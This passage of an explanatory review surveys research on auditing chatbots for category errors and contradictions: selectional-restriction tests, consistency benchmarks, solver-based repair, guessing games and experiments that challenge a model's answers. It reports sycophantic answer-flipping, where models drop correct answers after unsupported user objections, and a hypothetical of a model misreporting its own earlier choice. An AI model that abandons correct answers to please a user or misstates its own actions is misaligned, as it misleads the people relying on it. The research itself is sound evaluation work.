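A chatbot's claim to a human experience is not always an error. If the user asked it to play a chef, it can say that it tasted the soup. The table covers only experiences that require a body, because whether a language model could have feelings is disputed and an auditor doesn't need to settle it. These claims are often easier to catch as contradictions between turns. If the chatbot said in turn 2 that it is an AI and doesn't eat, its remark about last night's soup contradicts that statement, whichever account of category mistakes is right.

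### Metaphors and unlikely claims

People often say things that would be category mistakes if taken literally. A waiter who says "The ham sandwich left without paying" means the customer who ordered it. A crude checker would also misjudge some literal sentences. In "Lunch, which took place on Tuesday, was delicious", "lunch" refers to both an event and the food, so a program that classified it as only one of these would wrongly flag the sentence. It would be right to flag "The football game was delicious". Background assumptions also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "The priest is pregnant" can sound like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but normal to people who know of churches that ordain women.

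An auditor can check whether a chatbot is treating its own metaphor literally by looking at what follows it. Calling a laptop's battery tired is not an error if the chatbot then advises the user to charge it, but it is a category error if the chatbot advises resting the battery for a few days so that it can get its strength back.

Unlikely and impossible claims are also distinct from category errors. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 short phrases, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an "inconceivable" ending. The inconceivable endings put an abstract or non-physical noun where the phrase needs a concrete one, so they are the closest to category errors in the tests covered here. A group of 149 people sorted the completed phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event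 was, from 0 to 100.

| Group | Example | Sorted as intended | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People rated the impossible and inconceivable phrases almost equally likely, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They could still usually tell the two apart, so they must have been using something other than a simple judgement of likelihood. An auditor who asked only "How plausible is this?" would miss the distinction between a factual error (the freezer) and a category error (the sigh). But people also labelled 24% of the impossible phrases as nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones as merely impossible, so human auditors should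 expect some disagreement.

### How language models respond to wrong kinds of words

Linguists have long studied *selectional restrictions*, limits on the nouns a verb can sensibly take. "Eat" needs a living subject, so "the house eats the sandwich" violates its restriction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on pairs of sentences that usually differed by only one word. A model passed if it gave the acceptable word a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

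In one set of 30 pairs, a hamster either "explored" or "entertained" a backpack. BERT and RoBERTa preferred the acceptable verb in every scored pair, while XLNet did so in only 56%. In a companion set, the hamster "lifted" the backpack, which breaks no selectional restriction but is beyond a hamster's strength, and none of the three models did significantly better than chance. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on selectional violations in a set of 2,000 pairs that a program had generated from templates. This set included sentences like "Amanda was respected by some picture". BERT got 79% of the scored pairs right, RoBERTa 75% and XLNet 66%.

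Li and colleagues also examined the models' 12 layers, which process text in sequence. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors stood out from about the third or fourth layer and most selectional violations from about the ninth, while sentences that were only implausible didn't stand out at any layer. These results don't establish that language models process category errors in their own way, because one set of selectional violations stood out as early as the grammatical errors did, and in BERT and XLNet only the grammatical errors stood out at all.

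Results from more recent models seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues tested five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families on their 70 phrases. On average, every model assigned lower probabilities to inconceivable endings than to impossible ones, and lower probabilities to impossible endings than to improbable ones. A program that only counted word sequences in a huge collection of text couldn't separate these groups, so the models had learned more than which words occur together.

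*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. Each comparison had 154 pairs of English sentences and 57 pairs of Mandarin ones. One sentence in each pair described a possible event, and the other described an event that was impossible because a lifeless thing did something only a living thing can do. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence ended with an unrelated word and the impossible one with a related word. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible, whereas "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" is impossible. On this comparison, all the models, including versions of Llama 3, did no better than chance, and on average they preferred the impossible sentence. In a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), none performed above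 chance on it at any point in training.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of words. A sigh has nothing to do with baking, so a model could reject it either because it is the wrong kind of thing or because it is off topic. The second reason isn't available for a brake, which is related to cars. Category errors in real conversations are likely to resemble the brake example, since a chatbot tends to stay on topic. For instance, "the average customer" fits naturally into a conversation about a shop.

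An earlier experiment found a similar weakness when a chatbot had to notice someone else's error. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, asked ChatGPT questions that contained a mistake, such as which comic strip features Snoopy, the black and white cat (Snoopy is a dog). ChatGPT noticed fewer mistakes when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one, like "cat", than when it was more distant, like "mouse". Vicuna, an open-source model, didn't show this pattern. Calling Snoopy a cat is a falsehood, not a category error, but the result suggests that an automatic auditor could overlook errors that use related words.

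None of these experiments measures how often a chatbot commits category errors. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and compared probabilities instead of asking the models questions. A model that gives "brake" too high a probability might still answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

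### Yale, Scrabble and toes

In *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to build hierarchies of concepts, starting from a broad one such as "Animals" or "Drinks" and repeatedly asking for subcategories. The model sometimes listed a particular thing as a subcategory, such as Yale under Ivy League universities or Scrabble under word games. It also listed parts, such as toes under feet and knees under legs. These confusions were less common overall than the other kinds of error they describe, but the model listed parts very often when the topic was the body. The researchers judged the hierarchies by inspecting them and give no error rates.

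GPT-3.5 then checked its own suggestions by answering direct questions, such as whether an item was "a specific instance or a subcategory". This worked very well for instances and less well for parts. An auditor can use the same technique, because a chatbot that confuses two relations in passing may get them right when asked about the difference.

Some of the answers were also inconsistent with each other. GPT-3.5 classified healthcare facilities as commercial buildings and hospitals as healthcare facilities, but denied that hospitals were commercial buildings. As with the claims about Dana, any two of the answers can be true together but all three can't. Funk and colleagues suggest that the first answer may be wrong, or that it may make sense from an American point of view and the words are too vague for a strict hierarchy. Their program avoided the problem by assuming that a subcategory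 of a subcategory always belongs to the larger category.

### Chatbots that sound human

The closest study to cover whole conversations is *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). A language model played the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations with each of four systems: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three language models acting as judges then labelled the replies for 12 human-like behaviours, and a 13th, the use of first-person pronouns, was simply counted. The study also had 1,101 people talk to either a very human-like or a minimally human-like system, to test whether these behaviours affect how human a system seems.

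A chatbot can score high in this study without making category errors, since "I can help with that" contains a first-person pronoun but no mistake. An auditor would have to pick out the claims that only something with a body could truthfully make, then check whether the chatbot withdrew them when the user objected. A search found no tests that track category errors in language models across the turns of a conversation, so there is no measured rate to report for any of the four kinds in the table.

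## Experiments with logically linked questions

Contradictions are easier to measure than category errors. An experimenter can write questions whose correct answers are logically linked, put them to a model and check whether its answers are consistent. Experimenters usually report set-level consistency, the share of groups of related questions that the model answers consistently. Some researchers count a group as consistent if its answers could all be true at once. Others require every answer to match an answer key, which is much stricter because one wrong answer makes the whole group count as inconsistent.

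### A solver that checks every answer

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan wrote 390 case files about situations such as schedules, access rules and investigations. Each case file lists premises, and the model answers groups of about five questions about them. For each question, it must label a statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them or unknown.

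Suppose a case file states that Room 1 has ten seats and that meetings A and B, with six people each, take place there, but gives no times. (This fills in the details of an example that Salla and colleagues sketch.) A model answers "entailed" to "The meetings overlap" and, three questions later, "entailed" to "Everyone in Room 1 always has a seat". The right answer to both is "unknown". Each statement could be true by itself, but they can't both be true, because overlapping meetings would put twelve people in a room with ten seats.

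The system handles each question in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model translates its answer into a logical formula. "Entailed" becomes the statement itself, "contradicted" becomes its negation, and "unknown" produces no formula.
3. A solver adds the formula to the premises and the earlier answers, and checks whether the whole set is still satisfiable.
4. If it isn't, the solver picks out a group of answers that conflict given the premises. Here, these are the answers about the overlap and the seats.
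5. The model sees the conflicting answers and proposes a repair. It can change its latest answer, weaken the formula or withdraw an earlier answer.

The program gives priority to repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers, similar to the minimal change that belief revision calls for. This protects whichever answer came first, even if it is wrong. After two failed attempts, the program replaces the latest answer with "unknown". In a live chat, the user would have read the earlier answers, so the chatbot would have to tell the user about any change to them as well as correct the program's record.

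Salla and colleagues ran the full comparison on five models. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had the highest set-level consistency after repair. The table gives its results, with running time relative to direct answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Set-level consistency | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning before each answer | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
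| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

The majority vote gave the most accurate answers, but more than a third of its answer sets were still unsatisfiable because it decides each question separately. Checking and repairing took a little over half as long as voting and left only 6% of sets unsatisfiable. The other four models' scores rose from between 0.46 and 0.55 to between 0.88 and 0.92.

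Most of this gain came from replacing conflicting answers with "unknown". Averaged over the five models, set-level consistency rose from 0.52 to 0.84 when the program made only these replacements, and to 0.91 with the full repair. In principle, the replacements alone should make every set pass, since each set was satisfiable before the model added the conflicting answer. Something other than the logic must cause the remaining failures, perhaps the translation into formulas. Two annotators checked a sample of translations and judged about 93% of them accurate.

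### What the solver's score counts

The solver checks the model's answers together with the premises, so a single wrong answer can make the set unsatisfiable. This would happen if the case file put both meetings at nine o'clock and the model answered "contradicted" to "The meetings overlap". The model would have misread the case file without contradicting any of its other answers, but the score doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

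A set can also pass despite containing wrong answers. At 80% accuracy, a model whose mistakes were independent would get all five answers in a set right only about a third of the time, yet 56% of DeepSeek-R1's sets passed. The score is therefore neither a count of sets with mistakes nor purely a count of self-contradictions.

Answering "unknown" commits a model to nothing, so a model that always did so would have perfect set-level consistency but be useless. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that models do answer "unknown" even when the premises determine the answer. They catch some of these cases with the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and if a statement is unknown, so is its negation. A model that calls a statement true and its negation unknown breaks this rule, but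 a satisfiability check would find no conflict.

Salla and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from extra "unknown" answers, because the share of such answers hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In a second comparison, the solver check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's set-level consistency from 0.62 to 0.92. At least one answer must have changed in each set that became consistent, which is at least 6% of all answers, given about five answers per set. If the program replaced those answers with "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six percentage points, but it rose by only one, from 18% to 19%. DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy also differs between the two comparisons, at 0.80 in the first and 0.68 in the second.

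Salla and colleagues describe a baseline that most resembles a chatbot, in which the model receives the earlier questions and its answers before the next question. They warn that this could amplify early mistakes, but their main table omits this baseline. For the direct answers in the table, the model received only the case file and one question at a time, so it could not check for contradictions with its earlier answers. A chatbot with access to its previous replies might have started well above 0.56, or below it.

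The answer key has a smaller problem. Salla and colleagues state in one place that solvers verified all the labels, but in another that solvers checked a sample of 50 case files and that the other 340 rely on agreement between three human annotators. The solvers found no errors in the 50, so the labels are probably good, though finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with errors in up to about 6% of case files.

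### When one mistake fails a whole group

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, a 2026 benchmark with 493 groups of linked questions (1,904 questions in total). A model contradicts itself if, for example, it accepts "If it is raining, the ground is wet" but rejects the contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Of the 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 had the highest set-level consistency, at only 46.7%, even though it answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly.

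This looks like a serious tendency to self-contradiction, but ordinary mistakes could produce nearly all of it. Assume that a group counts as consistent only if every answer in it is right. The average group has 1,904 ÷ 493 ≈ 3.9 questions. If a model has an 83% chance of getting each question right, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then its chance of getting a whole group right is

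0.83^3.9 ≈ 0.48.

GPT-4.1's 46.7% is well within sampling error of this figure. The contradictions are still real under this assumption, since one wrong answer among several linked right ones usually conflicts with them. But we would then learn little about GPT-4.1 from the set-level score that we didn't already know from its accuracy.

The same calculation can't explain every model's result. The gap between accuracy and set-level consistency ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across the models. With 3.9 questions per group, if a model makes mistakes independently and at the same rate on every question, the gap can be at most about 46 points, at an accuracy of about 62%. A wider gap requires mistakes to be spread more evenly across the groups than they would be by chance. That could happen if many groups contained one question of an especially hard type.

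Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in a benchmark of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The first reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, the second asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", the third asks whether the ground is not wet (which reverses the right answer), and the fourth puts the question in the passive. A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five versions right.

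| Model | Base questions right | Consistent families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

These accuracies cover only the base questions, and the reformulations can be harder, so raising the accuracies to the fifth power, as with ConsistencyBench, would be a mistake. Two types of reformulation were harder for GPT-5.4-mini, which failed 80 of the 290 contrapositive pairs and 54 of the 350 double-negation pairs. These failures account for most of its 139 inconsistent families. Passive wording caused almost no failures. An average over all the questions would hide the model's weakness on contrapositives and double negations.

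A wrong answer to a question with two or three negations counts as a contradiction, but a person who gave one would probably have lost count of the negations rather than changed their mind. Gu and Chen suggest that models have much more trouble with negation than people do. They checked the wording by hand but didn't have independent readers rate how natural it was. Questions like "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" will rarely appear in the real chats an auditor reads.

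High reasoning effort left GPT-5.4's overall figure at 86.6% but greatly changed its results in two categories. The share of consistent families rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". In the second category, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and the answer key marks all of these answers wrong. Some may be defensible if the questions depend on inferring "some" from "all". In modern logic, "all the visitors signed in" can be true when there were no visitors, so it doesn't imply that some visitor signed in.

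These results also show a drawback of requiring every answer to match the key. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions of a question would have been consistent, but Gu and Chen would still count the family as inconsistent. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses a definition closer to what a consistency audit needs. Its benchmark of 3,200 test suites tests whether a model affirms a set of premises in separate queries but denies a conclusion that follows from them, as Macaw did with the magpie's wings. This is a failure whether or not the premises are true.

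### Repair without a solver

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* also proposes a repair method that works without retraining the model. It finds contradictions using natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and then repairs the answers. Across 17 models, this raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points. GPT-4o gained the most, at 19.7 points.

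Average accuracy also rose, by 2.8 points, which could explain much of the improvement. If every answer in a group must be right for the group to count as perfect, and mistakes are independent, then raising accuracy from 83% to 85.8% raises the expected share of perfect groups from 48% to 55%. The method may have worked mainly by correcting wrong answers, which is a good result but different from teaching a model to keep its answers consistent with each other.

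The solver seems far more effective, with a gain of 38 points for DeepSeek-R1, but the two figures come from different tests. In Salla and colleagues' experiment, the program repairs answers until they pass a solver's check, and a solver also determines the score. The benchmark includes a formal version of every case file, which nobody has for an ordinary chat.

An inference check works on ordinary sentences, so it avoids the translation errors that can cause a solver to return wrong results. But if it compares only two answers at a time, it will miss the conflict over the ten seats, because that conflict also depends on the premises.

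One alternative is to ask a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another, whether a whole group of statements is consistent. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) does this with smaller and smaller groups until it finds a minimal conflict, much like the procedure of He and colleagues described earlier. This method found substantially more of the contradictions than a judge that read all the statements at once, with few false alarms. In the worst case, though, the number of questions to the judge grows exponentially with the number of statements.

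These repairs are safe only if the system can tell a contradiction from a change in the facts. *LogicVault* uses a solver to check a running record of the model's statements, and sends any minimal conflict back to the model. A separate component, based on the AGM theory of belief revision, handles changes in the facts, such as a meeting that moves to a larger room.

### Changing the instructions between questions

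A company that runs a chatbot normally gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested whether changing these instructions, or whether the model has to reason step by step, makes its answers to related questions conflict. He put 120 pairs of questions to four models under six configurations, then compared answers given under the same configuration with answers given under different ones.

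Contradictions were roughly twice as common across configurations as within one. The models contradicted themselves even when nothing changed, so only about half of the contradictions across configurations are due to the change. The practical importance of a doubling depends on the baseline rate, since going from 2% to 4% would matter less than going from 20% to 40%. Subramaniam reports a p-value below 0.001 for the pooled results, but the same 120 pairs recur in many of the comparisons, so a standard test that treats the comparisons as independent will overstate the certainty.

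The effect varied with the kind of reasoning. Pairs that asked for the best explanation of some evidence (abductive reasoning) were the most prone to contradictions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in deductive pairs but increased them in abductive ones. This is plausible because evidence often has several possible explanations. If the grass is wet, a model might attribute it to rain in one answer and a sprinkler in the next, and writing out its reasoning gives it more opportunities to arrive at either explanation.

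This could affect a single conversation if the company edited the system prompt partway through, or if the user switched on a slower "thinking" mode between two questions. The transcript might not record the change, so an auditor would be right to report the contradiction but couldn't tell that the configuration had caused it.

### Games with a secret choice

Most of these experiments mix consistency with knowledge, because a model that gets more answers right has fewer chances to contradict itself. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using multiple-choice questions where every option is correct. They test whether a model's belief stays consistent as its context grows. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures,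 so Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and answers that look consistent don't necessarily occur together.

A guessing game gives the model the same freedom, since no secret is more correct than another. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model receives ten numbers between 0 and 99, secretly picks one and answers yes-or-no questions from a second model that is trying to guess it. Another version uses ten named things instead of numbers. After each answer, the experimenters copy the conversation and ask the model, in the copy only, which item it picked. The game then continues in the original conversation, so the model never sees what it reported.

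The game measures separately whether the model's answers contradict each other and whether the number it reports changes. If the model answers yes to "Is it above 50?" and later yes to "Is it below 30?", its answers contradict each other. If it reports 62 after the first question and 84 after the second, its reported number has changed, but its answers are still consistent as long as they are all true of both numbers.

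| Model | Game | Rate of change in reported choice, per turn | Dialogues with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Numbers | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Named things | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Numbers | 38% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | Named things | 38% | 41% |

Both models changed their reported choice at least once in every dialogue. When the choice was a number, they changed it at similar rates, but one model never contradicted itself in its answers, while the other usually did.

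The meaning of the last column depends on how one resolves an inconsistency in the paper. Luo and colleagues' formula defines the measure as the share of dialogues with *no* violation, so GPT-4o's 0% would mean that it contradicted itself in every game. But their results table marks lower values as better, which makes 0% a perfect score. The formula is probably wrong, because they write in the discussion that DeepSeek-v3.1 committed fewer violations with reasoning switched on, when its figure in the number game fell from 81% to 29%.

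The exact percentages deserve little weight. The samples appear small, since DeepSeek-v3.1's two figures would fit 17 of 21 dialogues and 17 of 41, and many of the dialogues share their opening turns. The judge model was also DeepSeek-v3.1, in its reasoning mode, and its instructions for the number game were to treat ambiguous cases as potential inconsistencies, which makes false alarms more likely.

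A training experiment supports the distinction between the two measures. Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 1,009 number games that contained no contradictions. When the training penalised changes in the probabilities the model gave to the ten numbers, its rate of change per turn fell from 37% to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every dialogue. When the training instead rewarded particular reported choices, the share of dialogues with contradictions fell from 100% to 14%, while the rate of change fell only to 32%.

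Luo and colleagues interpret the shifts in the reported number as drift in the model's internal beliefs. It is at least as likely that in many games the model never had a number in mind. It has to keep the number secret, so it can't write it into the conversation. When asked for it, the model can give any number that fits the visible answers, and a different one next time. Its internal processing of the earlier text could in principle carry a choice forward, but the results don't require this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extra reasoning, changed its reported number on every turn and still gave no contradictory answers, which is easier to explain if it had no number to remember. Luo and colleagues also report that the choice shifts unless the model can see it in the text, which fits both explanations.

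An auditor reading the game's transcript would be right to pass GPT-4o's dialogues, because an audit covers what a chatbot has openly said. But if the user then asked which number GPT-4o had picked, and it replied, "62, and I never changed it," that claim about itself might be false, and nothing in the transcript would contradict it.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game but scores only the answers. The model picks a noun from a list of 80 to 100, and a simulated user asks up to 20 questions about the word or the broader categories it belongs to. The model loses only if an answer is logically inconsistent with its earlier ones. A fixed rule checks this, which avoids the errors a judge model could make. Gemini 2.0 Pro had a success rate of 95.5%, and the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite versions had 91.2% and 82.5%.

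All three models are now old, and the games averaged only about six turns for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. Even so, the results suggest that models could keep simple yes-or-no answers consistent over a short dialogue well before they could do the same across reworded logic questions.

### Separate questions and conversations

These experiments differ in what a model can see when it answers, and this affects whether their results apply to a chat.

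| Experiment | What the model sees | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and Chen | One question | Any of five answers differs from the key |
| Salla and colleagues, direct answers | The case file and one question | The answers and premises can't all be true |
| Luo and colleagues | The dialogue so far | Contradictory answers or, separately, a change in the reported choice |
| Badola and colleagues | The dialogue so far | An answer inconsistent with earlier ones |
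| *MultiChallenge* | The dialogue so far | A reply that conflicts with an earlier one |

ECF-Bench, the benchmark of denied conclusions, also uses separate queries, and Subramaniam's design requires different configurations for related questions. The guessing games are true conversations, but very artificial ones, because the user asks only yes-or-no questions and the model has been told to keep its answers consistent with a secret.

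Of these tests, only *MultiChallenge* uses the kind of conversation people have with a chatbot, such as one about setting up an e-reader, and the model isn't told that consistency is being tested. Only 50 of its conversations test consistency, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A modest lead over another model here could easily be luck.

A contradiction rate measured by asking questions separately doesn't apply to a conversation. A chatbot whose earlier answer is still in its input can repeat that answer or work from it, much as GPT-4 did better in Fluri and colleagues' test when it answered a question and its opposite together. But if a chatbot repeats an early mistake, it will be consistent and wrong, and in a long conversation a chatbot may stop using what it said at the start.

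Asking questions separately is a better way to find contradictions between conversations, such as the shop giving different customers different delivery quotes. An audit of a single transcript can't detect these contradictions.

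## Experiments that challenge a model's answer

A model that answers consistently when unchallenged may still change an answer as soon as the user objects. To test this, experimenters ask a model a question, object to its answer without giving new evidence, and record whether the answer changes.

The FlipFlop experiment of 2023 was an early example. According to Li, Krishnan and Padman's *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), even "Are you sure?" could make a model in the experiment change its answer, and the changes often lowered accuracy. FlipFlop's results are now dated, but later experiments have kept its basic design and added more kinds of objection and longer conversations.

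### Four outcomes of a challenge

If the experimenter knows the right answer, a challenge has four possible outcomes. The model can keep a right answer, drop a right answer, correct a wrong answer or keep a wrong one. (Some models also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes the answer without correcting it.)

Counting how many answers a chatbot changes mixes faults with improvements. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 questions right, and each changes 16 answers when challenged. One changes 2 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 14 wrong ones, so it ends with 92 right. The other drops 16 right answers and ends with 64. Accuracy after the challenge can also mislead, because a chatbot that drops 10 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones still has 80 right.

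A high correction rate can be meaningless. On true-or-false questions, a model that reverses its answer after every objection corrects all its errors but also abandons all its right answers. With four options, switching to another option at random corrects about a third of the errors. Experimenters therefore have to report results for initially right and initially wrong answers separately.

Some answers that change after a challenge would have changed without one. In 2025, Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each of their hypotheses ten times without challenging its answers, and it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers for 13% of the hypotheses. Ideally, an experimenter would also send a neutral message instead of a challenge in some conversations, and subtract the rate at which answers change after it from the rate after a challenge.

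These experiments also need a reliable answer key. If a question has duplicate options, a model could switch from the keyed answer to an equally correct one, and the experiment would record a fault. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) re-analyses a test of seven models on 600 four-option questions, in which each model sees its first answer again along with one feedback message. Of these questions, 45 originally had ambiguous or duplicate options. They were later corrected, but one model was no longer available to answer the new versions, so the analysis excludes these questions for every model.

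### Changed answers and contradictions

Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user replies "I don't think so", and the chatbot answers, "Sorry, you're right, it's Sydney." The chatbot openly retracted its first answer, so the auditor records no contradiction. But the retraction was unjustified, because the user gave no reason to doubt the first answer and the chatbot didn't find one. An auditor should report this as a separate fault.

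If the chatbot had said "The capital is Sydney" without mentioning its earlier answer of Canberra, the two statements would contradict each other. Users can also prompt a contradiction by pretending to agree. If the user writes "Exactly, it's Sydney, right?" and the chatbot says "Yes", it has accepted Sydney without withdrawing Canberra.

The experiments described here mostly score whether the new answer is right and don't separate open retractions from silent switches, so their figures are not contradiction rates. An auditor can see from a transcript that an answer changed, but needs a factuality check to tell whether the change was an improvement. The transcript also shows whether the chatbot gave a reason. If it said "I added the delivery fee twice", anyone can look for that mistake in the earlier turn, but "You're right, I apologise for the confusion" gives them no specific mistake to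 check.

### Eight objections to a right answer

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested six models on 700 four-option questions about academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent it one message per round for eight rounds, drawn from a set of eight different messages. In one experiment they repeated a single message from the set every round, and in another they sent all eight in shuffled order.

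| Type of message | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Closed question | Asks "Are you sure?" |
| Open disagreement | Disagrees and tells the model to think again |
| Misleading suggestion | Proposes a wrong option and asks for the model's opinion |
| Emotional appeal | Claims to have trusted the model and to feel misled |
| Impolite tone | Calls the response stupid |
| Expert appeal | Claims to be an expert and says the answer is inaccurate |
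| Consensus appeal | Says that most people disagree |
| False agreement | Pretends to agree, but names a wrong option |

Some of these messages contain evidence. In ordinary life, an expert's disagreement is a reason to reconsider, and a majority's disagreement is a weaker reason. But none of the messages includes an explanation of what is wrong with the answer.

To score a conversation, *Firm or Fickle?* gives more weight to early rounds than to late ones. Let s₀ be 1 if the reply to the first message is right and 0 if it is wrong, let s₁ be the same for the second message, and so on up to s₇. The position-weighted consistency score is

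f(s) = s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + … + γ⁷s₇,

where γ is a number between 0 and ½. The experiments used γ = 0.45, so the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.2025 and so on, and a perfect conversation scores about 1.815. Three invented conversations show how the score works.

| Replies to the eight messages | Right replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 8 | 1.815 |
| Wrong once, then right seven times | 7 | 0.815 |
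| Right once, then wrong seven times | 1 | 1.000 |

A model that wavered once and then stayed correct scores lower than one that gave in at the second message and stayed wrong. This is deliberate, as keeping γ below ½ ensures that a difference in one round outweighs all later rounds combined. That makes sense if the user acts on the first reply. If the user reads to the end of the conversation, the last answer may matter more, so the score should be reported with the percentage of replies that were correct.

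The table below gives both for four of the six models. The paper's follow-up accuracy counts a question as wrong in every round if the first answer was wrong. The middle column is that figure divided by the first column, so it covers only the questions that the researchers challenged.

| Model | First answers right | Later replies right | Position-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 1.69 |
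| Qwen 2.5 Max | 73% | 83% | 1.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 74% | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 64% | 1.45 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct answers at first but was much worse than GPT-4o at keeping them when challenged. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest score, at 1.25.

Accuracy varied more from round to round when the messages differed than when the same message was repeated eight times. Llama's accuracy, for instance, fell from 51% of all 700 questions in the fifth round to 23% in the sixth. If each conversation had its own random order, every message would be spread evenly over the rounds, and such a sudden drop would be unlikely. The researchers probably used only a few orders, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a message from the effect of its position.

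GPT-4o's follow-up accuracy also depended on its system prompt. Over all the questions, it was 71% both by default and when the prompt described a sceptical user who might try to provoke errors, but it averaged 64% when the prompt described a friendly user who might not understand everything. A company that tells its chatbot to expect friendly customers could unintentionally make its follow-up answers less accurate.

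### A remedy based on confidence

*Firm or Fickle?* also proposes a remedy, Confidence-Aware Response Generation, which adds three steps to the conversation:

1. The program calculates how confident the model was in its answer, from the probabilities the model gave to the words of the answer.
2. It writes this number into the conversation history beside the answer.
3. The model reads the history, including the numbers, before it replies to the next objection.

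This raised GPT-4o's average follow-up accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% of all questions, and accuracy barely fell over the eight rounds. But the researchers challenged only right answers, so a program that ignored every objection would have got a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether the model became better at judging objections or just less likely to change its answers. To justify using the remedy, someone would need to show that the model still corrects its wrong answers.

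Li, Krishnan and Padman later tried the remedy on GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-5.1 got 98.5% of its later replies right without the remedy and 98.3% with it. When the researchers put random numbers in the history instead of real confidence scores, it got 98.9% right. They conclude that the random numbers worked better and suggest several reasons. But there was little room for improvement, and the differences come to a few dozen replies at most, so chance could explain them.

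They also found that the confidence scores bunched together around an average of 93.5%, and they blame the reasoning, which they think makes a model talk itself into certainty. The formula offers a simpler explanation. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of five pieces of text: "The", "correct", "answer", a colon and the letter of the chosen option. The required format fixes all but the letter, so the model should be almost certain of them. If it then gives the letter a probability of only 50%, its confidence score is

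0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.87.

The lowest score they report, 75%, would correspond to a probability of about 24% for the letter, which is close to a blind guess among four options. So a score in the nineties doesn't show overconfidence. They also found that the scores hardly predicted which answers were right. That finding is unaffected, because compressing the scores into a narrower range doesn't change their order.

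### Reasoning models under the same pressure

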